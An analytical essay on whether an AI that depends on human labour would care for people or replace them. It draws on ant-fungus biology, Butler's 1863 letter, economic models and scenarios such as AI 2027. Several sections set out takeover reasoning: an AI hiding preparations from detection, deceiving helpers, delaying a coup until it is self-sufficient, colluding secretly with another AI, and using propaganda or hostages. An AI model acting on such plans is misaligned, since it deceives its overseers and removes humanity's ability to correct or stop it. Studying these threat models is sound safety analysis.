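# Whether an AI that depends on humans would cultivate them or displace them

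## Parasites, hosts and what AI needs from people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computer chips in data centres. People make the chips, build the data centres, keep the power on and repair what breaks, and no AI system today could last long without them. One of the main worries about advanced AI is that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might become powerful enough to act against humanity. An AI that needs people has a reason not to destroy them. People disagree about whether it would also look after humans, how long that would last, and whether its care would be good for them.

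Some well-known descriptions of AI catastrophe omit AI's dependence on humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that losing a conflict with a high-powered AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a group that researches AI's long-term consequences, replied that an AI that killed everyone in something like present-day society would probably doom itself, because nobody would be left to run the power grid or make chips. This assumes the AI has long-term goals that its own survival would serve. AI Impacts grants that it might not, but points out that there would then be less reason to expect it to kill everyone. A reader commenting on the reply agreed that an AI would need living humans for at least some time, but complained that the reply overstated the obstacles because it never considered how a capable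 AI would try to get around them.

Many organisms cannot live without another organism, which may fare well or badly in the relationship. Its fate differs greatly between two of the best-studied examples, both involving ants and a fungus.

### A fungus that controls ants

Host manipulation is a change in a host's behaviour, caused by a parasite, that helps the parasite survive or spread. A famous example is *Ophiocordyceps*, a group of fungi that infect insects. Hughes, Andersen and colleagues (2011), in *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection*, studied it in carpenter ants in a Thai rainforest. A spore sticks to a foraging worker ant, and the fungus grows through the ant's outer shell and spreads inside. To reproduce, the fungus must push a stalk out of the back of the dead ant's head and shoot new spores from it. It cannot do this in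 the nest, because ants quickly clear away their dead. It also needs humid air, and develops best on leaves roughly 25 centimetres above the soil, whereas the ants nest about 20 metres up in the hot, dry canopy.

Infected ants go to where the fungus needs them. They leave the nest and wander alone through low plants, and repeated convulsions shake them to the ground, which seems to stop them climbing home. Hughes and colleagues watched 12 such ants for more than 20 hours. Ants that the team took from an ordinary foraging trail and put on the ground walked back to a tree trunk in a median of 28 minutes and climbed it. Around noon, an infected ant bites into the vein of a leaf. By then fungal cells fill its head and its jaw muscles have wasted away, so its jaws stay locked and its body hangs in place after death.

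The fungus gets all the benefit. Worker ants are sterile, so they can pass on their genes only by helping their nestmates. A worker that dies where its colony forages may even harm those nestmates.

Biologists often disagree about whether a host's odd behaviour is manipulation or a side effect of illness, according to *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites* (Hafer-Hahmann, 2026), a review of 207 studies of parasitic worms. For the ants, the evidence of manipulation is strong. *Long-Term Disease Dynamics for a Specialized Parasite of Ant Societies* (Loreto, Elliot and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier experiments in which the fungus's stalk failed to grow when researchers placed dead ants on the forest floor or high in the canopy, so where an ant dies matters to the fungus. *The First of Us* (Beckerson, Werner and colleagues, 2025) identifies a small protein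 that the fungus produces in much larger amounts while its host is climbing. Ants injected with this protein spent longer near citronella oil, an insect repellent, and touched and clustered with nestmates less. The fungus seems to control ants partly by dulling the sense of smell that ties them to their colony.

### A fungus that ants farm

Leafcutter ants cannot live on the leaves they carry home. They feed the leaves to a fungus in underground gardens and then eat the fungus. Their main food is the clusters of swollen, nutrient-rich cells it grows, according to *Evidence that the domesticated fungus Leucoagaricus gongylophorus recycles its cytoplasmic contents* (Leal-Dutra, Yuen and colleagues, 2023). The paper also cites an older finding that the clusters grow more densely when workers prune the garden. *Evidence of cellular adaptations in a fungal cultivar promoting resource exchange*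 (Stelate and Shik, 2025) describes how enzymes from the fungus pass unharmed through the ants' guts and return to the garden in their droppings, where they help break down fresh leaves. *Bacterial communities of fungus-growing ant queens are species-specific and suggest vertical transmission* (Sadowski, Sapountzis and colleagues, 2025) explains that a future queen stores a piece of the garden in a pocket in her mouth before her mating flight and, if she founds a colony, starts its garden with that piece.

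This is cultivation, which means protecting, feeding or multiplying another population because its work or products are useful. Cultivation does not require kindness. The fungus has done well in both numbers and territory, since a single colony can have millions of workers gathering food for it.

The ants and the fungus have also lost the ability to live apart. *Reciprocal genomic evolution in the ant–fungus agricultural symbiosis* (Nygaard and colleagues, 2016) found from the ants' genomes that they can no longer make arginine, an amino acid, which the fungus makes for them. The fungus has lost genes too and cannot live on dead plant matter as its closest wild relatives do, according to *From Plants to Ants* (Khadempour and colleagues, 2021). *The coevolution of fungus-ant agriculture* (Schultz, Sosa-Calvo and colleagues, 2024) dated the start of ant farming to about 66 million years ago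 and the first crop that could not live without its farmers to about 27 million years ago. Most farming ants still grow fungi that can live outside the nest, as the 2025 review *The fungus Escovopsis* notes. A population can therefore live under cultivation for a very long time before it becomes unable to live without it.

The ants may not fully control their crop. Stelate and Shik suspect that the fungus determines when the food cells form. If so, the ants can raise the yield only indirectly, by managing the garden.

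### The terms, and where AI fits

A parasite lives on or in another organism, its host, and takes what it needs at the host's expense. In a mutualism, both species gain. Obligate dependence, in which an organism cannot survive or reproduce without its partner, is a separate property that can occur in either relationship. The parasitic fungus *Ophiocordyceps* depends obligately on ants, which would be better off without it, while leafcutter ants and the fungus they farm depend obligately on each other.

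Virulence is the harm a parasite does to its host, and researchers commonly measure it as the reduction in host survival, according to *Complex interactions in the life cycle of a simple parasite* (2025). Its severity depends partly on how the parasite reaches its next host. For a parasite of ants, it also depends on whether one counts the ant or the colony as the host. *Ophiocordyceps* kills every ant it uses, yet Loreto and colleagues found it living alongside whole colonies for long periods. They examined 17 nests of another carpenter ant species in Brazil and found dead, infected ants beside every one. They tracked four of the nests over 20 months and counted 347 new bodies in the first six, about 14.5 per colony per month. No colony collapsed, and none got rid of the fungus.

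That result is relevant when the host is humanity. An AI's need for people in general would not protect any particular person, because the AI could keep the population going while using up individuals.

In the comparison with AI, people are the host. AI systems currently cannot operate without people, but people managed without AI until very recently. In that respect, AI resembles the parasitic fungus *Ophiocordyceps*. Those who expect AI to cultivate people predict that it would nevertheless behave more like leafcutter ants, with humanity as the crop.

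### What AI systems need from people

In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI risk, defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems and supporting machines that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to mine high-purity quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch chips with lithography machines (which print circuits using light), build power plants and other buildings, and maintain all of it with robots. Today's systems cannot do this, but Cotra thinks it more likely than not that some will be able to within ten years.

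Until then, people supply at least six things that AI needs. Some are physical and require manual work on site. Others are cognitive and require knowledge and judgement. The rest are institutional and depend on decisions that count only when a recognised person or body makes them.

| Need | What people do | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Chip making | Mine and refine materials, design chips, run the plants | Physical and cognitive |
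| Electricity | Operate power plants and the grid, replace failed parts | Mostly physical |
| Repair | Find faults, swap out worn equipment | Physical, with some cognitive work |
| Construction | Build data centres, factories and power lines | Mostly physical |
| Money | Invest, lend, pay for AI services | Institutional |
| Legal permission | Grant permits, make and enforce law | Institutional |

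Chips may be the hardest of these to replace. AI Impacts estimates that the processors that run AI last about five to seven years, so even with the power on, an AI cut off from new ones would run out of working chips within a decade. Each step of the supply chain is handled by a handful of companies in different parts of the world. Much of their knowledge is held by engineers who learned it on the job, and other organisations have struggled to copy these companies. The work doesn't involve especially many people. *Where Are the Jobs?* (Richter, 2026) uses American chip plants as an example of very high output from a small and highly skilled workforce.

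Construction needs far more workers. Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, estimates that building work tied to data centres has added 319,000 American jobs above the trend since 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026), which warns that the figure is based on trends and is not a count of hires. In a 2026 survey reported in Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*, 58% of construction firms said that data centres were increasing the competition for workers. Carpenters, electricians, heavy equipment operators, concrete workers and general labourers are most in demand, and data-centre jobs pay about 32% more than other building work. Google, Meta and the investment firm BlackRock are among the companies putting hundreds of millions of dollars into training more such workers, according to Business Report's *The AI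 data center boom is sparking fierce competition for skilled labor*, which relays reporting by The New York Times. The article adds that running a finished data centre takes far fewer people than building one. The number of builders an AI needs therefore depends heavily on whether it wants to grow.

According to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026), Goldman Sachs analysts argued in June 2026 that the biggest cloud-computing companies could spend about $1.1 trillion on infrastructure in 2027, and the bank estimates that these companies need roughly $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even. So for now, AI needs people as customers and investors as well as workers. It also needs public consent to build data centres. Under30CEO's *Construction Labor Shortage Deepens as Data Centers Outbid Locals*, which draws on CNBC, reports that voters backed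 several limits on data-centre projects in the November 2026 elections, and that the governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, wants to pause new approvals statewide until residents have more say.

These needs would probably end at different times. Better models directly reduce the cognitive needs, except for knowledge that has to be learned by working on the machine. The physical needs last until robots can do the work, although in the meantime an AI could supply the expertise itself and give people detailed instructions for the physical work (AI-directed human labour). An AI needs money and permits only while somebody can withhold the money or enforce the law. If it had seized power, it could immediately do without permits, but it would still need electricians.

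An AI that depends on humans would not need all of them. It would need technicians first, then the farmers, doctors and others who keep the technicians alive and working. How many more people it would need is much less clear.

### Four outcomes

Discussions of what an AI might do to people often run together four different results:

- AI systems kill people, possibly all of them.
- Machines take over the roles that an AI needs filled. This is displacement, and it leaves open whether the people displaced live or die.
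- People stay alive, perhaps in comfort, but have permanently lost the ability to decide humanity's future. This is disempowerment.
- People stay alive and remain in control, which includes being able to change the AI or switch it off.

Displacement has already begun on a small scale. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies announced between May 2023 and October 2026 and attributed to AI. Some of these layoffs may not have happened yet, but workers who do lose their jobs this way keep their lives and their right to vote. Complete displacement could mean that people live well on what the machines produce, live at the machines' discretion, or die.

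Needing people is a serious obstacle to killing all of them but a much weaker one to ruling them. Cotra points out that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last human, or they would not survive either. But Cotra also finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

### Three positions

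One view is that an AI that depends on people would cultivate them. It would keep them fed, healthy and working because it needed their labor, and humanity might do rather well as a result.

Critics of that view mostly accept that the AI would have this incentive but deny that it would last. They expect the AI to stop looking after people once machines can do the work more cheaply or reliably, and they expect a misaligned AI to work towards that point from the start.

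Another objection is that people have already lost control of their future if a system they cannot overrule manages their food, work and population size, however well it treats them. This objection would hold even if robots never arrived.

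## The argument that a dependent AI would look after humans

The idea that machines would treat people well because they need them dates back at least to 1863. In June of that year *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who had recently read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that people were building their own successors. He predicted that humans would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and he thought humans would probably be better off that way.

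Butler thought it reasonable to expect machines to be kind to people, as he believed people are to their livestock, because machines depend on people. They can't eat people, but they need them to build new machines, supply fuel, make repairs and recycle scrap. Butler asked readers to imagine that every animal in Great Britain except humans died and that the country could no longer trade. The loss of human life would be terrible, he argued, and machines would be at least as badly off if humanity disappeared.

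Much of the later debate concerns an exception that Butler himself made. In his account, machines depend entirely on people for the survival of their kind, but only until they develop reproductive organs of their own. Butler was not quite consistent about this, since a few lines earlier he had written that the making of new machines would always remain in human hands. He also admitted that people had an interest in giving machines the ability to reproduce, and that machines already helped to make other machines, but he thought it would be a very long time before they could reproduce on their own.

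Butler did not think kind treatment made the arrangement acceptable either. He ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if people could not do this, they were already slaves.

It is hard to know how seriously Butler meant this. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, notes that commentators disagree about whether he wanted to support Darwin's theory or criticise it. Two years later he published another letter in the same newspaper that treated machines as extensions of the human body rather than as a rival species.

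Butler then reworked the material into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as a treatise that persuades the people of an imaginary country to destroy their machines. The treatise repeats the case for kind machines almost word for word, but attributes it to people who are willing to accept a dishonourable future. The case is also more hedged, since the machines now depend on humans for their existence only "in a great measure", and they will rule with a rod of iron even if they are kind.

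The novel also broadens what counts as machine reproduction, no longer requiring one machine to make a complete copy of itself. Butler points out that many flowers can't reproduce without bees, and asks how many machines were made without the help of other machines. On this account, machines already have a reproductive system that includes people. People would then lose their protection when machines could reproduce without them, which might happen gradually, one job at a time.

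### Why killing everyone early would be a mistake

AI Impacts updated the argument in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), replacing Butler's examples of fuel and repairs with the power grid and the chip supply chain. Its conclusion is more modest than Butler's, since it doesn't predict kindness, only that an AI that killed everyone early would also destroy itself. AI Impacts answers four objections.

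One objection is that the AI might work out how to run the whole supply chain on its own. AI Impacts agrees that it might, but argues that it could not be confident without trying. If it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never used. Robots with hands as good as human hands would reduce this risk but not remove it, since most people have good hands and still find skilled trades hard to learn.

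AI Impacts argues that an AI wouldn't practise everything beforehand because people would notice. It is much easier to tell whether an AI is making chips or running its own power grid than whether it is lying about its goals. AI Impacts adds that asking an AI to prove it could rebuild itself, such as by designing a self-replicating spacecraft, would be obviously dangerous. I find it hard to rely much on detection because, as Butler argued, people want machines that can make machines.

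If companies automate factories and power plants to save money, an AI could openly practice running them without giving anyone cause for alarm.

Another objection is that the AI might enslave the people with the skills it needs, or perfectly persuade them to cooperate, until it had learned those skills itself. AI Impacts accepts this too, provided the AI could win the cooperation of everyone relevant. That would be harder than persuading a small, hand-picked group, because the relevant people live all over the world. Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't refute the claim that killing people early would be suicide for the AI, because the enslaved people would still be alive. It does show that an AI could keep people alive because it needs them, without treating them well.

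The remaining objection is that the AI might not care whether it dooms itself. AI Impacts concedes that some humans commit murder-suicide, and that the possibility of an AI doing the same deserves attention.

The reader who complained that AI Impacts had overlooked easy workarounds also thought that an AI would plainly need a habitable, populated Earth for some time, but that the post had not answered the interesting question of how long. Readers of a copy of the post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, suggested several ways to shorten that time. An AI might find a much simpler way to make its hardware, or take over enough automated industry to give itself years to learn the rest. One reader thought that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would surely have secured its independence beforehand, perhaps over a year or two of improving itself with help from people it had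 deceived.

Even with these workarounds, the core of the argument holds. A competent AI would still avoid killing everyone before it was ready. But the workarounds make the protection temporary, and how long it lasts depends on how inventive the AI is as well as on how hard chips are to make.

An AI's dependence on humans does not protect them if the AI fails to understand that it depends on them. Another LessWrong reader worried about a system strong enough to seize much of the world's computing, communications and power, but not competent enough to think through the consequences. It would do enormous damage and only later discover that it needs maintenance, with nobody left to provide it. The reader compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war.

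### The parable of the bees

Kiel Brennan-Marquez makes a broader case in an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. In the essay, the cleverest bees of 10,000 BC predict that humans will soon reshape the world and might destroy bees along the way, so they urge all bees to prepare. They are right that there is a risk, but they overestimate it because they overlook pollination, which gives humans a selfish reason to keep bees alive and even to protect them from other threats.

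Brennan-Marquez goes further than Butler or AI Impacts, arguing that an AI that doesn't need people today might still look after them in case they become useful later. Brennan-Marquez compares this to Ethiopian wolves, which walk among gelada monkeys without attacking the young. The leading explanation is that the monkeys make it easier for the wolves to catch rodents, so the wolves eventually benefit from sparing the young. Humans could one day be useful for travelling to find and collect rare materials, training robots, or teaching an AI about emotion and taste. Brennan-Marquez accepts that such an AI would in some sense be farming people, but doubts that this would be a catastrophe, and points to Bengal cats, which no longer have to spend their energy finding food.

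An AI that wanted people available in case they proved useful could keep only a small population, because keeping an option open usually takes far fewer resources than using it. A seed bank, for example, stores a few thousand seeds of a crop rather than growing a field of it. The AI would also have to weigh the possible benefits of keeping people against the danger that they would switch it off or build a rival. Training robots is an odd example of a lasting use for people, since doing it well would let the AI do without them sooner.

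Brennan-Marquez describes three common ways for powerful groups to live alongside others without catastrophe: cooperating with them, avoiding them and ignoring them. The author finds indifference the most plausible, with humans in the position of plankton, and does not claim that AI would probably treat people as people treat bees. On this view, AI would mostly leave people alone, which gives no reason to expect care. Brennan-Marquez also admits that indifferent humans have destroyed many rainforest species by accident.

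### The argument in steps

Put together, these versions give an argument with two conclusions:

1. The AI has long-term goals, pursues them competently, and can achieve them only if it keeps running.
2. It can keep running only if people do certain work for it.
3. So it will not destroy the people who do that work. (From 1 and 2.)
4. People do more of this work, or do it better, when they are healthier, more numerous or more willing.
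5. The extra work is worth more to the AI than it costs to keep people in that condition.
6. So it will invest in people's health, numbers or goodwill. (From 1, 2, 4 and 5.)

The conclusion in step 3 is fairly secure as long as premise 2 remains true. It requires only that the AI be competent, have long-term goals of any kind, and depend on humans. The argument doesn't rely on the biological claim that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, which people sometimes cite in support.

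Step 6 is what Butler promised and what most people mean when they say an AI would look after humanity. It is much less secure. A factory owner who can't do without workers has a reason not to kill them, but whether the owner has a reason to pay for a clinic depends on what illness costs the factory and how easily the owner can replace sick workers. In human history and in farming, one group has often needed another and treated it badly. A commenter on *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, another post that relies on AI's dependence on humans, remarked that human dependence on animals has produced enormous numbers of livestock, which has not been good for the animals.

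### When care would pay

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson (2025), offers the most explicit support for premises 4 and 5. Thompson assumes an AI that gives human welfare no weight. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. In the version closest to the cultivation argument, the AI is so strong that people can neither punish it nor escape. Every year it can buy the zinc, steal all of it, or tax people by taking some but leaving enough that they still find it worthwhile to produce more. It never buys, because taxing is cheaper. But if it steals everything, people produce less from then on.

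Let S be what the AI gets in the first year from stealing everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it gets every year from taxing. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the AI values zinc next year compared with zinc now. The AI does better by taxing whenever

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

In an invented example, stealing brings in 100 tonnes at first and 20 a year afterwards, while taxing brings in 50 every year. In that case, the AI taxes if δ is at least 50/80, or 0.625. Thompson expects a superhuman AI to be patient enough, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

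Thompson concludes that such an AI would govern like a rational autocrat and might have a reason to nurture people. The model supports the first claim better than the second, because its AI can buy, steal or tax, but cannot spend anything on making people more productive. The mathematics therefore shows when an AI would hold back from ruining people, which is closer to step 3 than to step 6. Thompson also accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient slave-owner would leave people enough to remain productive and would avoid torture that reduced their output.

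People do better in Thompson's model when they can move. If several equally strong AIs control different areas, each has to limit what it takes or its people will leave for a rival. People may even have some power over an AI that has only one chance to take from them. It can't steal zinc that nobody has produced yet, so they can refuse to produce more than they need to live on until it pays them in advance. This argument treats humanity as a single player that can keep to a plan, but billions of separate people, some of them desperate or deceived, would find it much harder to hold out.

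Competition between AIs can also work against people. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, test Butler's claim with a model of natural selection. Some AI systems in the model use some of their resources to help people, while others use everything they have to make more copies of themselves. If the helpful systems leave humanity healthier and better able to support AI, every AI that relies on people benefits, including those that did nothing. The helpful systems lose ground to their rivals because only they gave up resources. So even if premise 4 is true, premise 5 can fail, because the AI that provides the care may not be the one that gains from it.

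Helpfulness spreads only if people reward the helpful systems specifically. Lo and Zhao's main example is a failure that strikes every copy of a model at once, after which people choose which systems to restore. If they favour those that have helped them, helping works like insurance. But if people's accuracy in identifying those systems falls below a certain level, selection favours no help at all, even among AI systems that cannot recover without people. In Thompson's version with several AIs, people's freedom to leave has a similar effect, since an AI that treats them better keeps their work for itself.

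The weaker conclusion holds up better in Lo and Zhao's model. When AI systems can't restore themselves, a shrinking human population weakens them too, and under the model's assumptions they never drive humanity to extinction. This result doesn't require any AI to have goals or to understand that it needs people. The protection may still be too weak for the human population to grow.

How well an AI would look after people also depends on whether better care keeps leading them to produce more. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a model in which people need a certain share of the world's resources to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. A dependent AI produces less if people get less than that share, but giving them more adds nothing to its output, so an AI that doesn't care about them would give more only if they could bargain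 for it. If the real world works like this, an AI might keep people fed and housed but do no more. If people's work instead keeps improving as their lives improve, the AI has a reason to keep making their lives better.

Probably both patterns would occur, depending on the kind of care:

- **Health.** An AI has a clear reason to treat an electrician's broken arm, and to prevent the epidemic that would keep a whole power plant's staff at home. It has much less reason to pay for care in old age, unless workers would do worse or rebel without it.
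- **Numbers.** More people are useful to an AI that is short of workers, for example because it is building data centres quickly. One that only wanted to maintain what it had might prefer a smaller population, which would use less land and energy.
- **Goodwill.** This matters most where the AI can't easily check or force the work. Engineers at a chip plant can work slowly, hide what they know or sabotage a machine. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) also lists legal permission and social legitimacy among the things AI systems get from people, and these are hard to obtain from people who openly hate them.

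A very persuasive AI, however, might find it cheaper to win goodwill by convincing people that they were well off than by treating them well. Premise 4 would then be true and people would cooperate, but the AI would have spent its money on propaganda instead of on their welfare.

### Who the argument protects

Every version of the argument draws a conclusion about humanity from the AI's need for humans, but the AI might need only some of them. Butler compared machines without people to Britons without animals. Britons didn't need every animal, though, and their need for sheep didn't protect wolves. Similarly, beekeepers look after honeybees, while most wild bee species get no such care, although many of them pollinate plants too.

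An AI that needs human work has a reason to protect the people who do it and the people who keep them alive and working, including those who make farmers' tractors and those who teach the next generation of engineers. A modern economy depends on many such people, and an AI that got rid of the wrong ones might discover its mistake too late. A cautious AI therefore has a reason to protect far more people than it strictly needs, at least until it understands the economy well enough to know who is dispensable. How many people it would need is an empirical question that the argument for dependence does not settle.

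Critics of AI Impacts noticed this gap. One LessWrong reader suggested that an AI could put implants in a fraction of today's humans and make them do all the jobs that matter to it. Another expected that an AI expanding as fast as it could would keep a number of humans around, possibly for several generations, because that route to self-sufficiency would use the fewest resources. Both AIs depend on people and are consistent with step 3, but neither needs most of the people now alive.

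Farming shows that those who depend on a species can still protect only the members they find useful. Egg producers feed and shelter hens, but many kill male chicks soon after they hatch because males don't lay. Farmers also choose which animals breed. An AI that controlled human reproduction for the sake of its workforce might favour people who were skilled with their hands and unlikely to resist.

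A better reply is that an AI's need for willing workers could also protect people who do no useful work. Workers have parents, children and friends, and many care about strangers too, so an AI that killed or starved the unemployed would frighten and enrage the technicians it relied on. This reply depends on the goodwill part of premise 4, and it holds only to the extent that workers can find out what is happening and refuse to work. An AI could also keep the workers' relatives alive for a different reason, to use them as hostages.

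The argument gives the AI no reason to help people outside these circles of work and affection, and no reason to kill them. An AI might ignore them because killing them would take effort and risk a fight, or it might want the land and energy they use.

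## The argument that it would do so only until machines can replace human labour

Butler made an exception for machines that could reproduce without people, and critics of the cultivation argument think this exception matters more than his claim that machines would look after the people they depend on. People can strike, fall ill, start wars or switch an AI off, so, they argue, an AI that plans ahead has a reason to stop needing them. An AI with enough foresight not to kill its electricians too early would also develop machines that could do their work. A capable AI can end its dependence on people, much as a shipowner who depends on the wind can buy an engine, so it would look after them only until it had done so.

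### Using human industry to replace human workers

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI could become dangerous without first building a civilisation of its own, because it could use human infrastructure until it had developed something better. They make this argument in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). People have already built computers and industrial machines, so the AI wouldn't have to create a supply chain from nothing. It could use those machines to build its own, until it no longer needed anyone. Humans built a technological civilisation from nothing, and they think a much more intelligent system that started with modern industry would not find the task especially hard.

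The human precedent shows that this is possible, but it took people many thousands of years. Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate how long an AI would take, though the length matters a great deal to the people living through it. A fifty-year phase would cover most of the remaining life of nearly every adult alive at the start. Like AI Impacts, they expect a competent AI to leave human industry in place until it can manage alone. The two accounts differ mainly on how hard it would be for the AI to reach that point.

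*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the same website, says that "Happy, healthy, free people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem." It gives the example of chess, where a person and an AI playing together beat a person alone but lose to an AI alone. Doctors who use AI often diagnose patients less well than the AI does by itself. Both examples involve mental work, but much of what AI needs from people is manual. An AI without robots can't replace a failed electrical transformer by itself, for instance. Still, the examples suggest that once machines overtake people at a task, the two may not keep working as partners for long.

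Yudkowsky and Soares also think people reach hopeful conclusions by starting with a pleasant outcome and then looking for reasons an AI might want it. They would rather ask what the AI wants and how it could achieve that most efficiently. This criticism applies more to Brennan-Marquez, who listed jobs that people might one day do for an AI, than to AI Impacts, which started from what chips and power grids require.

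### A scenario in which people build their replacements

AI 2027 (2025), a fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes the replacement year by year. In the darker of its two endings, an American company deploys a misaligned AI called Agent-5, which could plausibly launch a coup by the end of 2027. It chooses to wait because people might still manage to switch it off. It could lose everything if a coup failed, and waiting a few years would reduce what it hopes to gain by only a tiny fraction.

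In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones for new factories, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high salaries and a share in the companies. Agent-5 guides them through every detail of construction using smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the factories make consumer goods or weapons, but most of the capacity goes into expanding production, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

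In the scenario, most diseases have cures by late 2029 and poverty has ended. By then, the American and Chinese AIs have secretly agreed on a joint successor that serves them both. People realise that they are obsolete. A few still trade with the robot economy, for example by collecting old equipment for scrap, while the rest pretend to do their jobs or live on a luxurious basic income. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

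In this scenario, the AI keeps treating people well after it stops needing their labour. People are most comfortable in 2029, when hardly any of them do useful work, because the AI still wants to avoid a fight while it gathers strength. An AI can therefore have two reasons to treat people well, its need for their work and its fear of their opposition, and one can end before the other. People in the scenario trust the AI more with each week that passes without treachery, but good treatment is poor evidence of good intentions, because a patient AI would behave the same way whether or not it planned to betray them.

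Kokotajlo has made the same argument outside fiction. According to a summary by Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, he expects the default path to lead to human extinction because AI could pursue its goals better without people, rather than out of hatred. The scenario shows how the steps could fit together, not how likely they are. It relies on an AI with no lasting interest in human survival, governments that take its advice, and workers who build whatever it tells them to.

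### From human hands to robot factories

The fullest account of the period when AI would still need people is *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It divides the growth of an AI-run physical economy into three stages: AI-directed human labour, then robot factories that need no people, and finally nanotechnology, which means building with machines on an atomic scale.

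Forethought expects AI to master thinking before manual work. Desk work leaves far more data to learn from, and software avoids many of the difficulties of the physical world. A company that had trained a powerful AI could also run millions of copies at once, but one that had perfected a humanoid robot would still need years to make millions of them. So for some time, AI could think better than people but have few robots to do physical work.

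During that time, workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI could watch what they did and advise them as they worked. It could use the recordings to reorganise whole factories, and it could coordinate large numbers of people on a single project. Forethought estimates that all this might raise physical output about tenfold, and gets there by multiplying three gains:

- The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and AI guidance could bring most workers close to that level. This gives a factor of 2.
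- The best firms are about three times as productive as the average, and AI could help the others to plan and organise as well as they do. This gives a factor of 3.
- People whose desk jobs AI had taken could move into manual work, which might double the number of manual workers. This gives another factor of 2.

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. Multiplying the factors assumes they are independent, and they may not be. A leading firm may be ahead partly because it employs the best workers, in which case the first two factors count some of the same advantage twice. It may also own better machines, which advice alone can't supply. With factors of 1.5, 2 and 1.5, output would rise only 4.5-fold. But AI might make workers better than today's best, which would raise the figure.

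Either figure would leave a lot to share. If output rose tenfold and people received only a fifth of it, they would still have twice as much as they have now. They might well receive that much, because the AI economy would be short of human manual labour, and anyone who wanted the economy to grow would have a reason to bid for that labour.

However, the same arrangements would weaken individual workers. An AI that watched chip engineers through a camera for a year could learn much of their unwritten knowledge and pass it on to a novice through an earpiece. The former office workers would also compete for the same manual jobs. An AI could end up needing millions of workers but no particular one, which would leave each of them poorly placed to ask for higher wages.

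The tenfold gain would happen only once. After everyone was working about as well as a person can, output could grow only with more workers, and people take nearly two decades to grow up. Forethought expects demand for more physical work to then drive the development of robots. People would keep the tasks at which they compared best with robots, and those would become fewer until robots outdid the best manual workers at everything. Once a large set of robot factories could together make every part they need, an AI that controlled them would no longer depend on people. Forethought's last stage, in which tiny machines multiply quickly for the same reasons that bacteria multiply faster than large animals, would come too late to affect this dependence.

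Forethought points out that people may choose not to automate all physical labour. If they do automate it, firms may simply be buying robots because they are cheaper than workers, regardless of any AI's plans. AI's dependence on human labour could therefore end even if every AI were well behaved. A misaligned AI would affect who controlled the robots afterwards.

### AI agents that hire people

Early versions of AI-directed labour appeared in 2026. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents behave in the real world, opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. According to blooloop, a trade news site, Luna chose the products and prices, posted job listings, interviewed people by phone and decided whom to hire. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Luna took on two full-time workers for the physical tasks it couldn't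 do. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay so that their livelihoods don't depend on an AI's judgement alone, though the company added, "For now."

Luna has been a lenient boss. *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), an article on the German retail news site etailment, reports that Luna let 27 late arrivals pass without issuing a warning, and describes Luna as generous with days off. Andon Labs still had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. After about five months, the shop had spent almost 40% of its $100,000 starting budget.

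Luna's kindness may simply reflect how its developers trained the underlying model. Nothing suggests that Luna was kind because it had worked out that happy staff would earn the business more, so its behaviour should not be read as cultivation. Andon Labs' founder Lukas Petersson noted that more ruthless models had made more money in tests. That does not necessarily mean that treating staff harshly is profitable, but a company choosing an AI manager for its profits might not choose the gentlest one.

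RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. Such cases seem to be rare. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined the listings that searches of RentAHuman and a much smaller rival returned on one day in May. It excluded advertisements and similar posts, which left 779 listings, about half of which required physical action. Only 72 came from accounts labelled as agents or bots, and 676 came from accounts labelled as human. The labels are unverified, and the 72 listings came from 20 account names.

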